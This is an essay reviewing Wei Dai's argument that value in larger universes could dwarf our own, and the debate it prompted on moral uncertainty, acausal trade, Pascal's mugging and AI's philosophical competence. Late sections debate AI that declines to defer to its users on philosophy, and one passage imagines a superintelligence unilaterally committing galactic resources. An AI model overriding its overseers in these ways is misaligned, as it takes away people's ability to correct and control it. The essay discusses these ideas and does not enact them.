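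Anyone who values a universe in proportion to its capacity would value the larger one far more than 100 times as much, because the larger capacity is a 1 followed by 10^120 zeros. The critic found it hard to see who else would value it even 100 times as much. A utilitarianism with a maximum number of people seemed "kind of wacky" to the critic, and hardly the main reason anyone cares about astronomical waste. The critic also saw no reason why theories that use some measure other than counting should give larger universes an overwhelming share.

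The gap between 80 percent and 50 or 60 percent isn't large. Dai and the critic disagreed more about what to do with the remaining delegates, who think the two universes are worth about the same.

### Two envelopes

The critic thought Dai was making the mistake behind the two-envelopes puzzle. One of two envelopes contains twice as much money as the other, and you hold one of them. You reason that the other contains either double your amount or half of it, with equal probability, so on average it contains 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.25 times as much, and you should swap. But by the same reasoning, you should then swap back. The mistake is using "your amount" as the unit. It is the smaller sum in one case and the larger sum in the other, so you can't average the two ratios.

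Universes allow the same slip. As an illustration, give half your credence to a theory on which the large universe is worth 100 times the small one, and half to a theory on which they are equal. With the small universe as the unit, the large one is worth 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 1 = 50.5. With the large universe as the unit, the small one is worth 0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.505, so the large one is worth only about twice as much. The result depends on a choice of unit that neither theory makes. The same calculation for other credences gives these ratios:

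| Credence that the large universe is worth 100 times as much | Ratio with the small universe as unit | Ratio with the large universe as unit |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50.5 | 2.0 |
| 60% | 60.4 | 2.5 |
| 80% | 80.2 | 4.8 |
| 90% | 90.1 | 9.2 |

The critic objected that someone with 10 percent on a model where the universes are equal shouldn't end up with a ratio of 100. The last column supports this objection. With 10 percent on equality, the ratio in that column can never exceed 10, so raising the factor of 100 would barely increase it. Later the critic mentioned a ratio of "only 5x", and Dai asked where the 5 came from. The critic never explained, but if the large universe is the unit, Dai's own 80 percent allows a ratio of at most 5.

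Reducing Suffering's *Two envelopes problem for brain size and moral uncertainty* argues that no unit is right, which would rule out the large universe too. Its main example is a choice between sparing one human or two elephants some pain. Suppose you are evenly split between counting all animals equally and counting an elephant as a quarter of a human because of its smaller brain. Helping the elephants is then worth 1.25 times as much as helping the human if you measure in humans, but helping the human is worth 1.25 times as much as helping the elephants if you measure in elephants.

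If the uncertainty were factual, such as how many neurons fire in an elephant's brain, a single theory of value would supply a common unit and resolve the puzzle. But when the uncertainty is between theories of value, you can multiply every value in one theory by 1,000 without changing what it recommends, and that theory then dominates the average. So the critic was right that 50.5 has no special standing, but 2 has none either.

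If both theories agree about the worth of one good life on Earth today, that life could serve as the unit instead, which favours the higher figure. But a theory with a ceiling may not value such a life as a counting theory does. Another commenter proposed scaling each theory by the best result one could expect from pursuing it alone. In the illustration, if both sizes are equally likely, this makes the large universe worth about 2.9 times the small one. The commenter worried that without such scaling, a theory that multiplies total welfare by the exponential of the population would eventually dominate everything, however implausible it is. Dai said that he too assumed independent scaling, and that he meant his argument for the total utilitarian part of a person, however large or small that part is.

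He answered the two-envelopes charge by proposing to give each way of spreading the caring measure its own delegates in the moral parliament, weighted by its ethical plausibility, instead of averaging. A substantial coalition would then consider larger universes potentially orders of magnitude more valuable. Reducing Suffering also prefers a parliament, for the same reason.

This removes the arbitrary unit, but it also makes the number 100 matter much less, because a delegate who thinks the large universe is worth a trillion times more has no more votes than one who thinks it is worth 100 times more. The number determines which bets the coalition would accept, but what the whole person should do depends on the coalition's share of the votes and on what it can get from the other delegates. The critic's remark that people who care about other universes won't dominate is still true in a parliament.

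### What our universe would fetch

The critic had another argument, which would make our own preferences between universes nearly irrelevant. If our descendants control astronomical resources here and can trade acausally, with each side acting on a prediction of what the other will do, they could exchange those resources for influence in whatever universes they care about. In an ideal market, our universe would be worth to them whatever they could trade it for, whether or not they cared about it for its own sake. The critic compared this to choosing between work and leisure, where how many hours to work depends on what your output sells for, not on whether you would want to own it.

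On this view, a universe's value should be judged by its price, not by one person's moral parliament. The price depends on the wishes of everyone who controls astronomical resources, weighted by the market value of what they control. Our own wishes are only a small piece of evidence about theirs. The critic expected the price to be a reason not to neglect small universes, because the wishes of so many parties are probably more varied than those of one person.

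Much depends on whether acausal trade resembles a market. The critic set aside friction and market failures, which may be considerable between parties who can never communicate. *Universes can specialize* also treats acausal trade as a market, though it says this isn't quite right. If prices exist, they may be low. The post gives the example of Alice, who badly wants a particular QR code somewhere in your universe. You can't charge her much, because others in your universe could make one too, and competition would push the price down to the cost of production.

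Dai objected that the critic's baseline was a future in which acausal trade already takes place. His own baseline was what can be gained "by just creating worthwhile lives in this universe". He chose it because he didn't think acausal trade was much more likely to work than the other routes on his list, and because he was writing for people who understood the importance of the far future but hadn't seriously considered other universes. He wrote that even the most sophisticated thinkers in effective altruism seemed to be among them, and named Will MacAskill, Toby Ord and Nick Beckstead.

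Dai and the critic can both be right, because they were answering different questions. If trade works, then our descendants can influence larger universes, which is what Dai set out to show and what the critic assumes. But someone who already expects such trade learns little from Dai about what to do with this universe's resources, since they are worth whatever they can be traded for in any case.

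### Pascal's mugging

Another objection to a multiplier without a limit is that Dai's larger universe may be like the reward in a Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger asks for your wallet and promises an enormous reward in return. You don't believe the stranger, but if value has no ceiling, the stranger can always name a reward large enough to outweigh your disbelief. Handing over your wallet then has the higher expected value.

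Dai wasn't sure. He first replied that whatever eventually solves Pascal's mugging might also show that we shouldn't try to leave our simulation, though he didn't find the analogy close enough to make this very likely. He also replied that he wanted us to reach a position from which we can definitively work out the right thing to do, and wasn't asking anyone to pay the mugger.

The second answer helps while few resources are needed, as when a few people think about philosophy. It helps less later, when someone has to decide whether to commit vast resources. One reader imagined a superintelligence announcing that, for reasons beyond human understanding, it will use 99.99 percent of the energy in every reachable galaxy on something that looks like senseless waste.

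Whether this is a mugging depends on the probabilities. Dai's argument needs four things (other universes, vast ones, simulations of us there, and decisions that matter there). If each had a 10 percent chance given the ones before it, the chance of all four would be one in 10,000. People insure themselves against less likely things than that. With a multiplier of 100, however, a one in 10,000 chance of controlling a larger universe is worth only 1 percent of ours. So if the multiplier is modest, the argument isn't a mugging, but it needs fairly high probabilities. With an unlimited multiplier, the probabilities hardly matter, and the argument is open to the charge again.

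The reader who had brought up observer weight agreed with Dai that the gain could be orders of magnitude larger than our universe and objected only to 3^^^3. Their instinct was that we can't care about anything much bigger than an exponential. That limit would also deal with muggers. One could keep flipping a coin and ask the mugger to influence the result, and the mugger's credibility would shrink exponentially with the number of flips. If value grows no faster than that, a long enough test can always offset the promised reward. This would never work for 3^^^3, because the number of flips needed would itself be a tower of 3s only about one level lower. The reader admitted that the idea might be "too convenient", and nobody has given a reason for stopping at exponentials except that it avoids such problems.

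### A physical limit on value

In *What Is the Upper Limit of Value?* (2021), Anders Sandberg, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and David Manheim tried to derive a limit on value from physics. They assumed a single universe that obeys the known laws of physics. We can never reach anything more than about 14.5 billion light-years away, and by one standard bound the region within that distance can store at most about 8 × 10^121 bits. Valuing something means comparing it with something else, and physical beings have to do the comparing. A finite region has finitely many states to compare, so the best can be only finitely better than the worst.

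They argued that this holds even for people who consider one good infinitely better than another. Suppose someone would give up any number of blueberries for one banana. The Milky Way has enough mass for about 3 × 10^45 blueberries, so giving a banana a finite value, slightly more than that of 3 × 10^45 blueberries, matches this person's preference in every choice they could actually face.

Sandberg and Manheim treated tiny probabilities in a similar way, using an example that also applies to the mugger. Robert gives up a guaranteed dollar for a 10^−100 chance of $100 billion. Even if he won, he could not reasonably believe it. A bank statement could be forged, and all the evidence he could ever collect would perhaps reach odds of 10^50 to one, far too little to overcome his initial doubt. Sandberg and Manheim found it absurd to choose something that one could never believe had happened.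 They suggested that a probability is meaningless for decisions if it is too small for any possible evidence to overcome. As a generous limit, they proposed one divided by the number of quantum states of the visible universe, which is about e^(10^123).

That limit alone wouldn't stop a mugger who offers 3^^^3 lives, because 3^^^3 is far larger than e^(10^123). Sandberg and Manheim's limit on value would rule out the offer, but they acknowledge that it applies only if there is one universe with known physics. They concede that value could still be infinite for someone who accepts both Tegmark's hypothesis and a decision theory in which choices can matter beyond their causal effects. Dai's argument uses both. They thought it "a bit perverse", but not inconsistent, to base ethics on such decision theories, whose defenders mostly recommend them for their good consequences.

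They also acknowledged that any chance of their being wrong would make expected value infinite again, much as in Pascal's wager. One of their replies, which doesn't depend on physics, is that the usual case for maximising expected value relies on gains and losses evening out over many gambles, and nobody gets to gamble repeatedly on which laws of nature are true. That is also a fair reply to Dai's Tom, who stakes everything he owns on a single question about the size of the universe.

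### If the multiplier is modest

If the critic is right and a larger universe is worth about five times as much as ours, Tom should not bet his $1 million against Eve's $100,000. That bet is worth taking only if a dollar does more than ten times as much good in the large universe. At a ratio of five, Eve would have to offer more than $200,000. She could afford to, but Tom would no longer sell his million for a cent, and the claim that total utilitarians should have traded away nearly all their influence in small universes would also fail.

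A factor of five also does little to justify a project that is very unlikely to succeed. The critic thought larger universes were significantly harder to influence than ours, except through trade, and that many of Dai's routes had only a tiny chance of working to begin with. A factor of five also matters little when an estimate may be wrong by many orders of magnitude.

Another reader gave a reason to expect such difficulty. Bostrom's simulation argument leaves open three possibilities, and on one of them most people like us live in simulations run in worlds like ours. In that case, our descendants might have to get out of several such worlds before reaching a much richer one. Dai answered that some copies of us run directly in richer universes, and that we can choose with those copies in mind whatever happens to the others. But on second thought he saw a drawback, since the copies in worlds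 like ours would also use resources on the attempt. A superintelligence might avoid this by waiting for a period of history that civilizations in worlds like ours have less interest in simulating.

Dai thought it fairly safe to conclude that the part of a person that wants to prevent astronomical waste probably shouldn't stop at this universe. This more cautious conclusion doesn't require a larger universe to be worth many times more than ours. Even if it were worth no more, influence over it could double what our descendants achieve. The critic didn't dispute that there may be value elsewhere, but pointed out that this needn't change what anyone does first. Someone evenly split between a theory that cares overwhelmingly about infinite universes and one that cares about all universes should probably still begin by preventing waste in this one, because our descendants would need its resources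 to trade with, or to look for another way to reach other universes.

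## What the argument implies for AI and for present priorities

In *Beyond Astronomical Waste*, Dai called for AI that is good at philosophy, because he thought our descendants would need a better grasp of philosophy to influence larger universes than to fill this one with good lives. He did not conclude that anyone should try to contact another universe soon.

### Mistakes that no experiment would correct

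Dai thought that no feedback was possible on most of the questions that larger universes raise. A mistake anywhere in the reasoning could therefore waste "a more-than-astronomical amount of potential value" without anyone finding out, whereas a civilisation that settles its own galaxy badly can see some of the results and try something else.

He gave four examples. Our descendants might never realise they could affect larger universes. They might miscalculate the expected value of trying, as people easily do in the two-envelopes puzzle. They might not know how to value what other universes contain. Or they might pick the wrong way to escape from a simulation or to influence the universe that runs it.

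Dai described the difficulty of valuing unfamiliar things as a problem of distributional and ontological shift. In machine learning, a distributional shift occurs when a system is used on cases unlike those it was trained on. A program trained to recognise cows in photographs of fields may fail to recognise one on a beach. People likewise formed their values among other people and animals on Earth, and applying those values elsewhere may produce senseless results. An ontological shift is a change in someone's account of what exists, and the terms they used to state their values may no longer apply to anything after it. Total utilitarianism, for example, assumes separate individuals whose lives go better or worse over time. Under other physical laws, there might be processes with no boundaries between minds, or with no order in time. Someone could know everything about the physics of such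 a process and still not know how much wellbeing it contains.

Some of these mistakes would be worse than others. A civilisation that overlooks larger universes would still have this one, but choosing a bad way out of its simulation might lose it both this universe and the larger ones, for instance if the simulators respond by shutting it down. Even fairly good judgement may not be enough to avoid all four of Dai's mistakes. If our descendants had an independent 90 percent chance of avoiding each one, they would avoid all four only about 66 percent of the time (0.9^4).

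Dai's total utilitarian side therefore wanted to improve our civilisation's philosophical competence, meaning its ability to correctly answer questions that have no agreed method or empirical test. Advanced AI was the best opportunity he could foresee for doing this. He wanted AIs that share our values and whose philosophical competence keeps pace with their other abilities, so that they can correct their users' philosophical errors instead of merely deferring to them. If people asked an AI to turn every reachable star into computers that run happy lives, a deferential AI would start building, while the kind Dai wanted would first point out that the same resources might do more good in another universe and explain why well enough for people to reconsider.

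### Deferring now and improving later

The critic who disputed Dai's multiplier agreed that without philosophical maturity we would miss most of the value we could have, but didn't think this depended on larger universes. A utilitarian who cares only about our universe still has to work out the best way to organise its matter, and could get that badly wrong.

Dai replied that some people think we already know enough to capture most of the value in this universe, for example by abolishing suffering or running a vast simulation designed around the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky's "Fun Theory". Others expect us to learn enough without special effort. Dai thought both views were less plausible if the goal includes value in larger universes. The critic accepted this as a further argument but considered the case solid without it.

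They disagreed more about deference. The critic's advice to secure this universe first leaves open what kind of AI to build in the meantime, and the critic thought an AI that defers to humans would be good enough. Those humans would be free to deliberate, learn and change themselves, or to build a philosophically wiser AI later and put it in charge. Hardly anybody wants AI to defer forever to humans as they are now.

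Dai doubted that most people would use this freedom well if their AI were brilliant at nearly everything else but deferred to them on philosophy. With its help, they might carry out what he called an adversarial attack on their own values, a term from machine learning for feeding a system inputs that make it fail. People could find arguments or experiences that change what they care about for no good reason, and then not want to change back. Even if they avoided that, they might get stuck at a level of philosophical understanding too low to deal with larger universes and never feel the need for a wiser AI. They might also cause moral catastrophes early on, such as suffering too great for anything later to balance out. Dai thought the best protection was for the first advanced AIs to be highly competent at philosophy, or able to become so as they improve.

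The critic answered that there are many ways to get people to do what they wouldn't choose, and asked why one should build an AI that refuses to defer about philosophy rather than one that refuses to defer about how people should deliberate. Dai said that how to deliberate is itself a hard philosophical problem, so the two proposals are not very different. The critic then asked why the philosophical competence of early AI matters so much compared with everything else that affects the future, and wanted some numbers in the answer if possible. Dai said he would think about it.

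Considering larger universes strengthens Dai's case about the danger of getting stuck. People who organise their own galaxy badly may notice because some of them will be bored or miserable, but neglecting larger universes would produce no such warning. A contented civilisation would then have little reason to build a better philosopher. The critic's plan works only if somebody stays curious about questions that don't affect anyone's comfort. That is a modest requirement for a civilisation with billions of years ahead of it, unless it has already spent its resources or committed itself to a plan.

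### "Pretty good" and optimal futures

In *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty*, Wei Dai (2019) listed the ways he could see to handle unsolved philosophical problems in AI and argued that all of them look hard. A commenter, William_S, asked how much philosophy we need to solve, and suggested that perhaps we could easily solve enough for a "pretty good" future, while an "optimal" one would require answers that are very hard or impossible to find.

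Dai cited his essay on larger universes as one reason to expect difficulty, but he conceded "a significant chance that we could just get lucky". Influencing larger universes might be impossible or not worthwhile, and then we would lose nothing by never working out how. He still thought it unwise to rely on being lucky. He also thought the philosophical problems would probably take at least a hundred years to solve, and that in practice this is not very different from thousands or millions of years.

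William_S then explained that a pretty good future could be one in which our descendants live happy lives but never affect another universe. On this view, Dai had shown that more work on philosophy is worthwhile because we risk losing a lot of value, but not that a pretty good future requires it. That seems right as far as larger universes are concerned. How much value such a future would lose depends on the disputed multiplier. If our descendants could control one larger universe worth five times as much as ours, filling only ours would get them a sixth of the available value. Dai's case for a worse outcome rests on the corruption of human values, which could spoil this universe too.

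The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah was more optimistic than Dai about corrigible AI, which lets people correct it and helps them do so. If enough of the people overseeing such an AI cared about philosophy, Shah expected them to solve the problems eventually with its help. Dai objected that companies compete for customers, so their AIs will have to give users what they ask for, and the users would then need to be careful about philosophy too. If AIs obey the companies instead, Dai argued, the people who run those companies gain enormous power, which can corrupt them. Dai added that even an AI that asks its user what to do may influence the user's values through its questions. Shah agreed that the companies' power was a problem, and suggested that the AI could put off risky questions until it and the people using it had developed a theory of how values become corrupted.

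In Wei Dai's view, AI could do little to speed up philosophical progress if people had made little progress beforehand on metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophy is and how it reaches its answers. Working out how to do philosophy is itself philosophy, and technology would be advancing quickly in the meantime. Shah saw no reason why human neglect of a problem should make AI bad at it. Shah's concern was whether AI would widen the existing gap between technology and philosophy. He thought AI might even narrow it, because humans are only just capable of philosophy and so there may be more room for improvement. Shah called these intuitions extremely fragile and probably wrong.

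Two readers who reviewed *Beyond Astronomical Waste* some years later valued it mostly for what it implies about philosophy. One found the title a helpful name for the idea that deeply confusing philosophical problems may keep us from most of what we value, but had not built on the essay and wanted a review from someone who thinks more about such matters. The other at first considered the subject "above my paygrade" and even dangerous, since a philosophical mistake might doom one's universe for a silly reason. This reviewer later came to think that becoming philosophically competent may be among humanity's most important goals, but that people with present-day brains shouldn't act mainly to affect other universes on a large scale. The reviewer would leave negotiating with other universes to a vastly greater mind that is confident in its philosophy.

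That fits Dai's essay, which leaves the job to a superintelligence. It is also compatible with his later habit of writing partly for possible simulators, which risks little because he would mostly write the same things anyway.

### Why a remote problem is on the 2025 list

In *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (4 November 2025), Dai called an AI safety problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can recognise it and see why it matters. He thought they were unlikely to release an AI while a legible problem was visibly unsolved, but might do so without noticing an illegible one. Solving only the legible problems could therefore do harm, because it brings forward the release of superintelligence and leaves less time to solve the others. In his view, making an illegible problem legible would be almost as good as solving it.

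His list followed five days later. In a comment under *Problems I've tried to legibilize*, he explained that he mainly wanted to make it less likely that leaders, officials and voters would let superintelligence arrive without knowing about some of the problems or understanding their importance, rather than to get the problems solved faster. He doubted that even the greatest plausible effort could make all of them legible to the people who matter, and he placed some hope in future AI advisers. As a shortcut, he suggested that decision-makers could learn that there are probably important problems they don't understand, and that acting only on the ones they do understand is very risky.

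One commenter doubted that leaders stop even for problems they understand, and noted that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's chatbot, Grok, called itself "MechaHitler". If that is typical, making problems legible to leaders will achieve less than Dai hopes.

The same commenter later objected to this entry and wanted to rank problems by how plausibly each would lead to catastrophe if left unsolved, assuming the AI is already corrigible and aligned in the ordinary sense. "Beyond Astronomical Waste" did badly on this test because the commenter considered it a "super-esoteric" problem that nobody needs to solve before an aligned AI exists. The commenter added that the longer a problem goes without a clear account of how it would lead to catastrophe, the more likely it is never to cause one.

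The commenter is right that the solution can wait, but only if whoever is in charge when the question comes up is able to answer it and willing to ask it, and nobody has already used up the resources or permanently fixed civilisation's goals. Dai's fears about people getting stuck or corrupting their values are reasons to think that ordinary alignment doesn't guarantee these conditions. The test also cannot detect the kind of loss that worries him, because a civilisation that missed its chance to influence larger universes might look like a complete success.

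Still, this entry on Dai's list is unlikely to persuade a government to slow down. Its importance depends on other universes, simulations and a disputed decision theory, and a minister who doubts any of these can dismiss it. Another entry, the corruption of human values by AI, supports the same case for philosophical competence without any of those premises.

### Pausing first, philosophy second

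Dai's first choice is to pause or stop AI development, and making AI better at philosophy is part of his second choice. He explained this order under *Problems I've tried to legibilize*, after a reader asked whether anyone could improve an AI's philosophical ability faster than its other abilities. Good philosophers reason precisely, notice when they are confused and turn their confusion into useful questions. An AI that learned these skills would probably become more capable at everything, and so more dangerous.

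Dai agreed that this was a major risk and added two others. There may not be enough time to improve AI's philosophical competence significantly. It may also be much easier to make an AI seem philosophically competent than to make it so, which would give people a false sense of security. Even so, he had some hope that the reader's worry was mistaken. The best scientists and managers tend not to be the best philosophers, which suggests that it is possible to excel at one skill without excelling at the others, although an AI can pick up additional skills more easily than a person can. Philosophical reasoning may also be a slow, general method that people use where they have nothing faster. Improving it would then help more with philosophy than with mathematics or engineering, which have faster methods.

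Dai thought somebody would eventually have to make AI better at philosophy, but he preferred to wait until people are smarter on average and understand philosophy itself better. Waiting could require a long pause in AI development. Elsewhere on his list, he says AI poses so many separate risks that short pauses may help surprisingly little compared with long ones.

Forethought's Fin Moorhouse interviewed Dai in 2026 about whether the wisdom of the most advanced AIs must lag dangerously behind their abilities in coding, mathematics and science. Dai has argued for several years that it could. AI training needs either huge amounts of data or fast, cheap feedback, and philosophy has neither. In 2026, mathematicians can have a computer check every step of an AI's proof, but philosophers have no such check. Dai has also suggested that AI might slow philosophy down, by producing plausible arguments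 faster than sound ones or by persuading people that their own bad ideas are good. As a reason for hope, he has noted that philosophers don't have to wait for experimental results, so AI might speed up philosophy more than science.

The blogger Bentham's Bulldog, in *Can AI do philosophy?*, agrees that the biggest difficulty is the lack of a general way to verify philosophical answers, but is more hopeful that AI could do good philosophy. A later Forethought interview raised the question of whether we could recognise an AI that was better at philosophy than any human, since it is hard to judge work beyond one's own level. This is also a problem for Dai's proposal, because if users who make philosophical errors can't tell a sound correction from a persuasive mistake, an AI that corrects them could do more damage than one that defers to them.

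### A similar case without other universes

In *Better Futures* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill argued that people who care about the long-term future should try to improve the futures in which humanity survives, as well as make survival more likely. Suppose we have an 80 percent chance of surviving this century, and that the future, if we survive, will be only 10 percent as good as it could be. Removing all risk to survival would add 20 percent × 10 percent, or 2 percent of the value of the best feasible future. Making every surviving future as good as possible would add 80 percent × 90 percent, or 72 percent, which is 36 times as much. MacAskill said these figures were close to his own views. He was less sure how much anyone can do to improve such futures, and thought this uncertainty was the main reason not to rank that work above work on survival.

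MacAskill and Moorhouse define a best feasible future as one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. If humanity has a better than one in 10,000 chance of controlling a universe worth five times ours, then a future that only fills our universe with good lives has less than half the best feasible value, and they would not count it as "mostly great". But their argument doesn't depend on other universes, since people could also fall far short in ours by adopting the wrong moral views.

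MacAskill recommends something close to what Dai wants from AI. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, he hoped AI advisers would push back on their users where appropriate, as a virtuous person would, instead of serving the users' narrow self-interest. He also wanted ways to slow the period in which AI rapidly improves itself, so that people have time to react. This supports the critic's claim that the need for wiser AI doesn't depend on larger universes. A commenter on *Problems I've tried to legibilize* also made the connection, and thought that people at AI companies often want a wonderful future but don't realise how easily they could miss the best futures.

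Dai was surprised that MacAskill, who expects so little of the future by default, would rather pause AI once it reaches human level than pause it now. One argument for waiting is that AI could by then help solve the problems, which might make the pause ten times more useful. Dai replied that there can be more than one pause. An early pause would set a precedent and give people time to make AI better at philosophy, so it could help more in the next one. Without an early pause, he expected the AI available during a later one to be much better at science and manipulating people than at the philosophy people would want from it. He acknowledged that if there is only enough will for a single short pause, it is unclear when to use it.
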